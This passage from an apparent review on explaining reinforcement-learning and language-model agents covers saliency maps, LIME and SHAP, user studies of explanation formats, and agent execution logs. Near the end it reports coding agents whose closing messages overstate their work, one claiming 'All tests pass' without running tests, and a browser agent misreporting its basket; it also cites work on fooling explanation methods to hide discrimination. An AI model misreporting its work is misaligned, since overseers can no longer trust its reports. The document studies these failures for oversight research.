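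The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. The share who correctly chose the agent with the more robust strategy rose from 35% to 58%. With the maps, 68% also recognized that the other agent mainly used the marks. Some of the improvement could have come from watching the agents twice. The fault was also particularly easy to show on a map, because the marks had a fixed place on the screen and the agent had no legitimate reason to use them.

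Maps can also give developers a clue about where to look for a problem. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers noticed that a poor agent's map didn't mark the ghosts. The map didn't show why, but it led them to check the rewards, where they found that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it.

A similar check could help the staff of a depot whose robots use cameras. If a map suggests that a robot's decision to stop depends on a poster across the street, they can test this by covering the poster and seeing whether the robot still stops.

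### Adding a caption

A language model could describe a map to lay people who can't interpret it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested this with 128 people and seven explanation graphics, including LIME and SHAP charts and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Everyone saw each graphic with and without a caption written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, captions raised average agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Reported understanding rose most for the circuit-board heatmap.

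The study measured only whether people felt that they understood. Participants didn't have to predict an output or find an error, so the results can't distinguish real learning from an illusion of understanding, which Truss and colleagues acknowledge a logical-sounding caption could create. The participants were also unusual for lay people, since 59% said they used explanation tools at least weekly.

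Some of the extra trust may have come from promotional claims about the graphics. The language model was instructed to present them as decision support and include any known improvements in accuracy. Participants therefore read in the circuit-board caption that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That improvement is a good reason to give heatmaps to inspectors, who need to know where to look for a fault, but it doesn't help anyone understand how the model found this fault.

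None of the seven graphics concerned an agent that makes a series of decisions. A caption for the delivery robot's map might read "The robot charged because of the rain, the distance and its battery level." Most people would probably say they understood it. Asking them what the robot will do tomorrow, when it is dry and the customer is 5 blocks away, would be a better test.

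## Simple models fitted around one decision (LIME and SHAP)

Like many saliency maps, LIME and SHAP work by changing the inputs to one decision, but they also show whether each input counted for or against it. They give each input a positive or negative number, usually shown in a bar chart. Both methods were designed for classifiers, so researchers apply them to agents by treating each possible action as a category.

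### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a complicated model may behave quite simply for inputs that are very similar to each other, much as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. The method works as follows:

1. Describe the input by parts that people can recognize, such as the words in a text.
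2. Make variations of the input by removing parts at random.
3. Give each variation to the model and record its output.
4. Give each variation z the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear model, which adds up one number for each part that is present. These numbers, called coefficients, are the explanation.

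LIME looks for the linear model g that minimizes

Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, z′ lists which parts are present in z, and Ω is a penalty for using too many parts.

For the delivery robot, "removing" a fact can mean replacing it with its value on an easy trip, with a full battery, a customer 2 blocks away and dry weather. There are eight variations:

| Facts kept from the wet trip | Battery | Distance | Weather | Round trip needs | Action |
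|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2 | dry | 4 | go |
| Battery | 10 | 2 | dry | 4 | go |
| Distance | 20 | 4 | dry | 8 | go |
| Rain | 20 | 2 | wet | 8 | go |
| Battery and distance | 10 | 4 | dry | 8 | go |
| Battery and rain | 10 | 2 | wet | 8 | go |
| Distance and rain | 20 | 4 | wet | 16 | go |
| All three | 10 | 4 | wet | 16 | charge |

Let 1 stand for "charge" and 0 for "go". If all eight variations count equally, each fact gets a coefficient of 0.25. If the weight halves with every fact removed, each gets 0.44. The robot is the same in both cases, so the size of the bars depends partly on how the designers define closeness.

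Neither linear model describes the robot well. The second gives 0.74 for the wet trip, where the robot always charges, and 0.30 with one fact removed, where it never charges. A sum of separate effects can't express a rule that needs all three facts at once. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model behaves this unevenly near the decision. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the variations and showing users the result.

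LIME is most useful when it exposes something obviously wrong. In the LIME paper's experiments, people without expertise used it to pick which of two classifiers would work better on new data. Another classifier in the paper sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared mostly in the atheist messages by accident. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but it is often much less obvious which of an agent's inputs shouldn't matter.

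### How SHAP works

SHAP takes its numbers from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. His answer was to imagine the members joining one at a time, note how much the winnings change when each one joins, and average this over every possible order. The Shapley value of member i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

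The sum covers every group C that doesn't contain i. Here n is the number of members, |C| is the size of the group, and v(C) is what the group wins. Shapley proved that this is the only formula that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, members who always contribute equally get equal shares, members who contribute nothing get nothing, and a member's share in two games combined is the sum of its shares in each.

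*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used this formula to explain models by treating the inputs as members and the model's output as the winnings. Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other situations and averages the results.

The number of groups also doubles with each added input, from 8 for three inputs to about 69 billion for 36. A version called Kernel SHAP tests only a sample of groups and fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does. It gives each group the weight (n − 1) / [(n choose |C|) × |C| × (n − |C|)], which makes the coefficients approximate the Shapley values. LIME's weights don't guarantee this, so its coefficients may not add up to the model's output.

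### Three equal bars

We can work out the Shapley values from the table of eight variations. The robot charges only when all three facts from the wet trip are present, so whichever fact is added last gets all the credit. Each fact is added last in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 2/6, or one third.

Three equal bars would show a lay reader that rain, distance and battery all pushed the robot towards charging, compared with an easy trip. Like a saliency map, they would not show what the trip required or what would have happened if the robot had left. The reader might also think that each fact is responsible for a third of the decision, and so that the robot would still be fairly likely to charge if the rain stopped, when in fact it would leave.

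Very different rules can produce the same bars. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can form a majority, so each has a Shapley value of one third. A robot that charged whenever any two of the three facts were present would also get three equal bars on the wet trip. The difference between the rules matters to a customer who can prove that the rain sensor was faulty and the day was dry, because the first robot would then have left at once, while the second would have charged anyway.

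The bars also depend on the comparison. Instead of one easy trip, we can compare the wet trip with the average of all 200 states, in which the best policy charges 40% of the time:

| Compared with | Battery | Distance | Rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One easy trip | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| The average of all 200 states | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The battery gets almost no credit in the second row. On its own, a battery level of 10 units makes the robot less likely than average to charge, because 10 units are enough for seven of the ten combinations of distance and weather. This cancels most of the credit the battery gets for being too low on this trip. The calculation is correct, but a reader would probably conclude that the battery hardly mattered, even though 6 more units would have made the robot go.

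### What goes wrong with agents

Common versions of SHAP ignore how the inputs are related when they fill in missing ones. Suppose the robot also received a reading of its spare energy, which is −6 units on the wet trip. SHAP might combine that reading with a full battery, a nearby customer and dry weather, even though the four can't occur together. Beechey and colleagues argue that an agent's response to an impossible situation can't be interpreted.

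They prefer to average over situations that the agent actually encounters and that match the known facts, but this can give credit to inputs the policy never uses. If it has rained only on cold days, temperature and rain carry the same information and get equal credit, even if the robot doesn't use the temperature. This could mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a policy uses a customer's address.

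In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) encountered the problem of related inputs with a real robot arm that moves a lever. The arm's joint angles and its distance from the lever both indicate where the arm is. As the arm pushed the lever, ordinary SHAP gave more credit to distance, while a version that accounts for causes gave more to the joint angles. The researchers found the second version more intuitive because controlling the joints requires information about their positions, but this argument only supports its plausibility. They also had to specify the order of causes by hand, and the software required them to include links they knew might be false.

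Results can also change from one run to the next. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that people should not overlook. If LIME drew at random ten times from the robot's eight variations, with repeats allowed, it would have about a one-in-four chance of never trying the one that removes only the battery. Larger samples solve this for three facts, but an agent with hundreds of inputs has too many combinations to try them all. Developers can at least run the method several times and show how much the bars vary.

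The number of charts is another obstacle. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) applies LIME to trained policies and gets a separate explanation for each available action. For the power-grid agent with 219 actions, that would mean 219 explanations for every decision.

Averaging the charts doesn't solve this. Beechey and colleagues prove that an input's Shapley values for an action always average to zero over all the situations an agent encounters, weighted by how often it encounters them, because each value measures a departure from the agent's usual behaviour. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) avoids the cancellation by ignoring the minus signs, but the bars were still close to zero for one game-playing agent that took the same action throughout. Most people would ask why such an agent always takes that action, and the chart doesn't explain it.

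### Actions, results and predictions

An input can influence what an agent does without affecting how well it performs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives the example of a driver who turns left at a junction because of a road sign, although both roads are equally short, so the sign affects the turn but not the length of the trip. Earlier researchers had applied SHAP either to an agent's policy or to its predictions of reward, and the paper shows that neither approach reveals which inputs help the agent perform well.

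Their framework, SVERL, calculates separate Shapley values for the agent's action, the return it achieves and the return it predicts. For the result, it estimates what would happen if the agent had to act in this situation without some of its inputs. We can do a simplified version for the robot's wet trip by filling in missing facts from the easy trip:

| What the bars explain | With no facts | With all three facts | Share of each fact |
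|---|---|---|---|
| The choice to charge | 0 | 1 | +0.33 |
| The return it achieves | −10 | 9 | +6.33 |
| The return it predicts | 10 | 9 | −0.33 |

If the robot didn't know the facts, it would expect an easy trip, leave and break down. Knowing them lowers the return it predicts by 1 point, because it has to charge, but raises its actual return by 19. A bar chart labelled only "importance of rain" could show any of these three numbers.

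Explaining the result can also expose a mistake. The robot trained only in wet weather has 10 units of battery but charges needlessly before a dry 4-block trip. Compared with the easy trip, battery and distance each get +0.5 for the choice to charge, which looks sensible. Each gets −0.5 for the return, which shows that acting on them lost the robot a point.

These charts are difficult even for experts. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues explained in detail why one coordinate of a simulated taxi's position mattered more than the other. They later found that they had swapped the two values. Their explanation had sounded reasonable because it considered only some of the combinations that a Shapley value averages. They now warn that Shapley values don't reveal causes or an agent's internal reasoning, and that people should test any explanation they base on them.

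Calculating the values also takes a lot of computation. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate them. On a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 53 situations, the estimates were close to the exact values, though errors in one network carried over to the next. They also trained the networks on a version with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion situations, but nobody can calculate the exact values there to check the estimates.

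When an agent keeps learning, its explanations can describe an outdated version of its policy. In the small game, updating the explanation network once or twice for every update to the agent led to large errors when the agent's policy changed quickly. Ten or more updates for every agent update kept the errors fairly low. If a depot's robots learn on the job, the staff need to know which version of the policy a chart describes.

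None of this work on SVERL tested the charts on users, and the researchers say such testing is an essential next step. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out the actions of a Ms. Pac-Man agent, but from a decision tree rather than SHAP bars. The tree's inputs were 16 numbers that a neural network had extracted from the screen. The first question in the tree was whether number 13 was at most 0.81, which would mean little to a lay person, and a SHAP bar for "number 13" would be no clearer.

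### Misleading explanations and what an auditor can check

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that the owner of a classifier that discriminates by race or gender can make both methods give harmless-looking reasons for its decisions. They tested classifiers, but the methods query an agent's policy in the same way. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. Even if a defence stops one kind of manipulation, an auditor who receives finished charts from a company still has to check whether they are accurate.

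*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies auditors who can see only a model's decisions and the explanation supplied with each one. They can check whether these are consistent, but this may take an enormous number of queries, especially when a model has many inputs. This is largely because each explanation may apply only to inputs very similar to the one it explains, so an auditor may rarely see a second decision to check it against. In such cases, users can't rule out that the explanations are completely made up.

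*XAudit* (2022) reports more hopeful results. In its experiments, explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the worst cases remained bad. But it leaves audits with approximate or incorrect explanations to future work, and auditors have most reason to worry about those cases.

A decision tree for the whole policy is easier to check because it predicts an action for every situation. The robot tree with battery thresholds of 4 and 10 predicts that the robot will go on the wet trip, so a single run is enough to prove it wrong. Three equal bars for the wet trip don't predict what the robot will do for a customer 1 block away, so no run to that customer could contradict them.

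This advantage comes from covering the whole policy, which models other than trees can also do. Qian and colleagues compared trees with two kinds of linear model fitted to whole policies. Linear regression did worst in most cases, partly because it treated the numbers assigned to the actions as quantities. Logistic regression, which scores each action separately, kept 99% of one agent's return in a spacecraft-landing game, while a tree kept 82%. An auditor could test either of these models in any situation.

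Local explanations can still reveal a factor that a small tree leaves out. An auditor who sees the bar for rain could run the robot on the same trips in wet and dry weather and discover that the tree with thresholds of 4 and 10 is unreliable in rain.

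## Experiments comparing explanation formats

A company that wants to explain its delivery robot to customers has to choose between a tree, a paragraph, a map and a chart. Most of the studies described so far don't show which works best, because they compared one kind of explanation with nothing or with a weaker version of itself. A few experiments have compared formats directly, but they measured different things, and a format that does best on one measure can do poorly on another.

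### What a test can measure

Gyevnar and Towers list ways to test what an explanation enables people to do. The table applies the main tests to the delivery robot and adds two other common measures, reliance on wrong advice and self-report.

| Measure | Example for the delivery robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | What will it do with 12 units before a wet trip of 3 blocks? | Often easy to guess, and tells little about a long run |
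| Goal | Is it trying to deliver parcels, stay dry or keep its battery full? | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | What is it trying to do over the next few steps? | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Changed situation | What would have made it go? | A counterfactual explanation may give the answer away |
| Task performance | Do a dispatcher and the robot deliver more parcels together? | People may do well without any explanation |
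| Reliance | Does a manager stop the robot when it is about to make a mistake? | Researchers must plan the mistakes in advance |
| Self-report | Do you feel that you understand the robot? | Measures opinion only |

Gyevnar and Towers also suggest timing people's answers, though times vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the explanation. They recommend including a baseline group that gets no explanation.

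Tests with people are still uncommon. Towers and colleagues cite a survey by Milani, Topin and others in which only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning included a user study. Many existing studies rely on participants' ratings. For example, the eight gamers who evaluated *CausalXRL* agreed that its explanations helped them understand the agents, and the researchers concluded from such ratings that the explanations were "highly effective". Qian and colleagues had people rate their trust in an agent and in a readable copy of it, and called this a "trust calibration" task. But trust is well calibrated only if people trust reliable agents more than unreliable ones, and a rating alone can't show whether they do.

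Ratings are still worth collecting, because people may ignore an explanation they dislike. The trouble starts when researchers use them as evidence of understanding.

### Better predictions from trees, better ratings for text

*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) compares four ways of presenting the policy of a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) describes the same experiment, with the same 231 participants and main estimates, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

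Each participant received the policy as a decision tree, a plain text, a "modified text" with simpler wording and indentation, or a short program made of if-else statements. The experiment had three stages:

1. Participants watched a one-minute video of the car, which either reached the finish line or crashed. They then saw four clips of eight seconds each, chose the car's next actions from five options, and said how confident they were.
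2. They made the same four predictions again, this time with the explanation.
3. They rated how useful, easy to use and trustworthy they found the system.

The researchers combined accuracy and confidence into one score:

score = Σ c₂δ₂ − Σ c₁δ₁

Here δ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, c is the person's confidence from 0.2 to 1, and the numbers 1 and 2 mark the rounds before and after the explanation. Someone who answers wrongly with confidence 0.6 before the explanation and correctly with confidence 0.8 after it gains 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 points.

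In the second round, people with the tree got about 1.1 more of the four predictions right than people with the plain text, and about 1.3 more than people with the modified text. On the combined score, people with the tree scored 2.5 points higher than people with the modified text, and people with the program scored 1.4 points higher. Yet people rated the modified text as significantly more useful than either the tree or the program. That rating was based partly on their agreement with the statement "Using this explainable agent will improve my performance". The format had no significant effect on trust.

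Tambwekar and colleagues report that people with little computing experience predicted better from the modified text than from the tree. However, the figures seem to describe how the gap between the formats changes with experience, and the 2023 paper reports only better "relative" scores. If so, the tree's lead of 2.5 points shrinks by about 2.2 for this group, which leaves the two formats roughly level. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience, so the tree's large advantage may be limited to a minority who were already used to following rules of this kind.

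The program was the format most likely to put novices off. One participant called it "functionally useless", and another said it made them doubt their first answer. Some also criticized the text, including one who wanted several of its sentences combined into one.

Everyone made the second set of predictions with an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much people would have improved just by seeing the clips again. That doesn't affect the comparison between formats. The researchers suggest that the format may have made no difference to trust because participants had nothing to lose if the car crashed.

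### Higher ratings without better answers

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Silva, Schrum and colleagues compared seven explanation formats with no explanation. Their 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about everyday life with advice from a virtual agent. One question asked which season would best suit a hiker who likes cool weather, wants to avoid insects and heavy rain, and has allergies when flowers bloom. The agent gave wrong advice on five of the 14 main questions, each time with an explanation that supported the wrong answer.

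Afterwards, participants rated 30 statements about the explanations from 1 to 7, for a maximum of 210 points.

| Format | What participants saw | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The second-likeliest answer and what would have to change to make it the agent's choice | 177 |
| Similar cases | Three earlier examples with their answers | 172 |
| Sentence | The most relevant fact in the question | 170 |
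| Feature scores | A relevance score for each fact | 167 |
| Expert vote | The share of experts who chose the answer | 166 |
| Decision tree | A flow chart with three true-or-false checks | 164 |
| None | Only the advice | 158 |
| Probabilities | A table with a probability for every answer | 145 |

Counterfactuals were the only format that people rated significantly above no explanation. People rated the table of probabilities significantly below every other format. The expert vote used the same main figure as the table, but put it in a sentence such as "85% of experts agreed on this answer" and left out the other percentages. Silva and colleagues suggest that this sentence implies a reason for the advice, that most experts chose it, while a probability alone does not.

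Despite these differences in ratings, the groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they got right, how long they took, how much they trusted the agent or how often they followed its advice. People who gave higher ratings answered slightly more accurately (a correlation of 0.15). With about 36 people in each group, the study could have missed small differences between formats.

The experiment provides little evidence about how to explain a strategy, because the agent's advice on one question had no effect on the next. Participants were told that a different agent was advising on each question, so they had no reason to look for one agent's habits. The researchers also wrote all the explanations themselves and improved them in pilot studies. An algorithm may find much worse counterfactuals for a real agent.

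The study shows most clearly that presentation matters, since lay people disliked a table of probabilities but accepted a sentence with the same figure. The high rating for counterfactuals is harder to interpret, because in the house-price experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, the only counterfactuals that significantly improved understanding were those with a range.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

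In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues studied an agent that made a series of connected decisions in a simple strategy game. It chose which quarter of the map to attack, and the damage it took in one battle carried over to the next. The participants were 124 students who had never taken an AI course. About half studied engineering, and 97 had played at least ten hours of similar games.

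One group of participants saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each action, one saw both, and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before they saw what it did and why, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers checked the descriptions for four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximize its score.

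Only the group with both maps and bars wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, participants who had seen bars did significantly better than those who hadn't. The difference for maps was smaller and not statistically significant.

The two formats also drew attention to different things. Eight people noticed that the agent expected penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The agent had learned its action values while making some moves at random, which sometimes hit allies, and it still expected those penalties after the random moves stopped. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when it was close to being destroyed, ten had seen the maps.

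No explanation format consistently led to the best predictions of the agent's actions, and no group's predictions improved over time. At one decision, 77% of participants were wrong, mostly because they expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that was weak or threatened an ally. At some easier decisions, at least three-quarters of the participants who had no explanation were right.

For three decisions, the group with both formats made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. In one of these, a simple guess that the agent would attack the weakest enemy was correct, but people with both formats tried to weigh everything they had seen. That group also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. More information helped people describe the agent after two hours, but sometimes made them worse at predicting a single move.

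### Recognizing what an agent wants

Towers and colleagues tested whether people can identify an agent's goal from explanations. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people game situations with one of four kinds of explanation and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions for each kind of explanation and said how confident they were in each answer.

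| Explanation | Correct goal | Correct when confident or very confident | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The video was the only explanation that helped with every goal, though the share of correct answers with it ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts.

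The reward chart was useful mainly for the agent that tried to lose a life. Only that agent had negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign. The sentence about the next action seemed to help only with the surviving agent, possibly because people tended to guess "survive" whatever they saw. The saliency maps steered people towards particular wrong answers. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was a wrong one.

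People rated the sentence almost as highly as the video for understanding, but those who read it did barely better than chance. This makes sense because a person can understand "the agent will move left" without learning why.

People's confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy except with the video. People were confident or very confident in more than half of their answers about the next-action sentence, and 72% of those answers were wrong.

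No group in the study watched ordinary clips of the agent playing, so the video may have succeeded because it showed behaviour at all, rather than because of the method used to select that behaviour. Several participants said the task or the explanations were confusing, and the researchers would use clearer descriptions and more questions if they ran the study again.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Audience | Task | Formats | Outcome |
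|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tambwekar and colleagues | 231 online workers, 46 with some computing experience | Predict a car's next actions | Tree, plain text, modified text, program | Trees gave better predictions than text, but people rated modified text as more useful |
| Silva and colleagues | 286 online workers | Answer everyday questions with an agent's advice | Seven formats or none | Counterfactuals had the highest ratings and probabilities the lowest, with no difference in accuracy or compliance |
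| Anderson and colleagues | 124 students without AI training, mostly gamers | Describe a game-playing agent and predict its choices | Saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither | Only both together led to better descriptions than neither, and no format was consistently best for predictions |
| Towers and colleagues | 100 people recruited online | Identify an agent's goal | Video, reward chart, next action, saliency map | 53.0%, 34.9%, 28.7% and 22.5% correct, with confidence a poor guide to accuracy |

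Trees did well in the car experiment but made no difference to accuracy in Silva and colleagues' experiment. In the first, the tree contained the whole policy, so participants could follow its branches to work out what the policy would do. In the second, the tree supported one piece of advice about a hiker or a vegetable garden, and participants could ignore it and use common sense.

The results for expected rewards differ too. Anderson and colleagues labelled their bars with descriptions such as "enemy fort destroyed". Their participants had a 20-minute tutorial and several minutes for each decision. Towers and colleagues' chart showed how much reward to expect and when, but not what the reward was for. Their median participant finished the whole survey in 14 minutes. Someone unfamiliar with the delivery robot would have the same difficulty with "10 points after four blocks", but could learn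 something from "10 points for the delivery".

Differences in labelling may also explain why saliency maps helped somewhat in the strategy game but were misleading in Ms. Pac-Man. Anderson and colleagues made separate maps for properties that players knew, such as an object's health or whether it was a friend or an enemy. A SARFA map only marks areas of the screen. Even the better-labelled maps were introduced in a misleading way, as participants heard that they were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

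In most of these cases, a format did well when it gave people the information they needed for the test in a form they could use. Boggess and colleagues give a similar reason for why their explanations of robot teams succeeded: the explanations separated conditions that were certain from those that were only possible, so people could predict more accurately whether a task would happen. A good score for predicting the next action is therefore weak evidence that an explanation reveals a goal, and a company should test explanations on the question its own customers will ask.

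*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations slowed readers down and left them less satisfied. One way to shorten an explanation is to cover only why the agent chose its action over the alternative the person has in mind. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested this with agents whose beliefs, desires and intentions are written into their programs. In one of his examples, an agent fetches its staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. Explaining why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing one takes only two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own.

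Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the shorter answers and trusted the system more after reading them. But he found no clear benefit from giving explanations, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. That fits the strategy-game experiment, in which people with the most information made some of the worst predictions.

None of these experiments establishes which format is best for lay people in general. Engineering students who play strategy games may find a chart of rewards much easier to understand than a customer waiting for a parcel would. The car experiment also suggests that even a little computing experience can change which format works.

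### Confidence and wrong advice

Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then an explanation of it. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, but the explanation significantly raised their confidence. The researchers had told them that the system was usually right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done much better by copying its answers.

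*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which two kinds of explanation, one of them about the system's uncertainty, left people's confidence unchanged. The explanations also did little to warn people when the advice was wrong. People who saw the explanation of uncertainty rated their confidence at 5.80 out of 7 when the advice was right and 5.76 when it was wrong.

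Overconfidence can lead people to follow bad advice. The 2025 review describes a study by Bansal and others with more than 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept a system's decisions even when those decisions were wrong. One possible reason is that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment that led to this conclusion. When the system in that experiment was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

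Silva and colleagues, by contrast, found that explanations had no effect on how often people followed wrong advice. This may be because the agent made a mistake in the practice round and participants saw the correct answer and their own running score after every question, which regularly reminded them that the agent could be wrong. Someone who supervises a delivery robot may not get this feedback, and may learn of a mistake only when the robot breaks down.

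Silva and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that people may accept an agent's advice even when they disagree with it, perhaps because the agent always sounds certain. In an additional analysis, they examined whether participants said they agreed with the agent after each question. When its advice was wrong, people with decision trees tended to agree, while people with feature scores or a one-sentence reason tended to disagree. Yet the groups followed the wrong advice about equally often. The researchers treat this as a lead for further research because they measured agreement with a single question each time.

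*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reviews evidence suggesting that people rely less on bad advice if they have to engage with an explanation before they decide, and that explanations help more when they show where a system might fail. For example, a depot's screen could prompt the manager to check whether the battery covers the round trip before it displays the robot's plan, and could warn that the robot can't detect road closures.

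Most of this evidence comes from people judging separate pieces of advice. People who work alongside an agent can learn its habits over time. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tested explanations taken directly from the policy of an agent that shared a task with a human partner. People adapted to the agent faster when it gave spoken explanations, with no significant difference in mental workload, but they felt less of a bond with it. The researchers think that speech leads people to expect a better partner than the policy can deliver. They recommend testing such explanations with novices.

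## Explaining language-model agents from their records

The delivery robot observes three facts and chooses between two actions. A language-model agent that books hotels or repairs software takes in text of any length, including the user's request, web pages and its own earlier notes, and its actions include any search or command it can write. It also puts part of its plan into words and leaves a long execution trace.

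This makes trees and bar charts hard to apply. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses SHAP as an example. SHAP relies on testing combinations with some parts missing, but an agent that can't read web pages or run its tools usually fails, so most combinations don't help measure how much each part contributed.

Explaining each part separately isn't enough, because an error may not show until many steps later. Zhu and colleagues describe a misreading that narrows the agent's reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool after four steps, and causes a visible failure only after seven. A saliency map for the misreading and a log entry for the failed command can't be combined into an explanation of the run, because they have no common unit. The execution trace at least covers the whole run, and recent methods start from it.

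### Plans, logs and closing messages

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers gave work to coding agents. A full session leaves three records: the agent's initial plan, the log of its tool calls, and its closing message to the developer. The agent writes the plan and the message, but the software around it records the tool calls.

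The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical closing message contained four claims. On average, a message referred to about one action in eleven. When a language model inferred the kinds of action the agent had taken from the message alone, its list scored 0.20 against the real log, where 1 is a perfect match.

A summary has to leave out some of the agent's actions, or it would be as long as the log. But the amount left out is a poor guide to whether the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where that happened, the share of actions left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

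Some messages also contained claims that the log didn't support. One agent reported "All tests pass", although it had only searched the test files and never run them. It is unclear how often this happens. The researchers had a language model check such claims against the logs, but in a sample of 99, the model accepted 66 and a person accepted only 36. They therefore draw no conclusion from the model's counts, and this disagreement is a good reason not to rely on one language model to check another's claims.

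The plan can't replace the log either, because agents dropped an average of 28% of their planned steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also report that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its closing message resembled the plan rather than the log. At least part of this trend follows from how they measure resemblance. If the log contains every planned step in the planned order, any sequence that the message shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the message can't score as closer to the plan. It can do so only when the agent skips or reorders planned steps, which makes some upward trend almost unavoidable.

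Many models also write out reasoning before they act, but the log contains little of it. Only 11.5% of the sessions included any reasoning, and the typical passage was 40 characters long, which suggests it was a summary.

### Reading the whole log

If the agent's closing message gives too little detail, people could read the full record instead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm try this with an agent that uses a web browser. The display showed the agent's plan, its actions, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

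One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent hadn't used the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Even careful readers can be misled, because many entries in such a display are the agent's own descriptions. In a food-ordering task, the agent wrote that it had put three items in the basket. A participant believed this, although the basket held only two.

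These participants already knew how such agents work but still found the text long and repetitive. A lay person returning to a finished task an hour later would probably find it no easier to read.

### Predicting a model from its own explanations

People can also ask the agent why it did something. Like the rationales written for game-playing agents, its answer may sound right without giving the real cause of the action. One test is whether the answer helps people predict what the agent will do next time.

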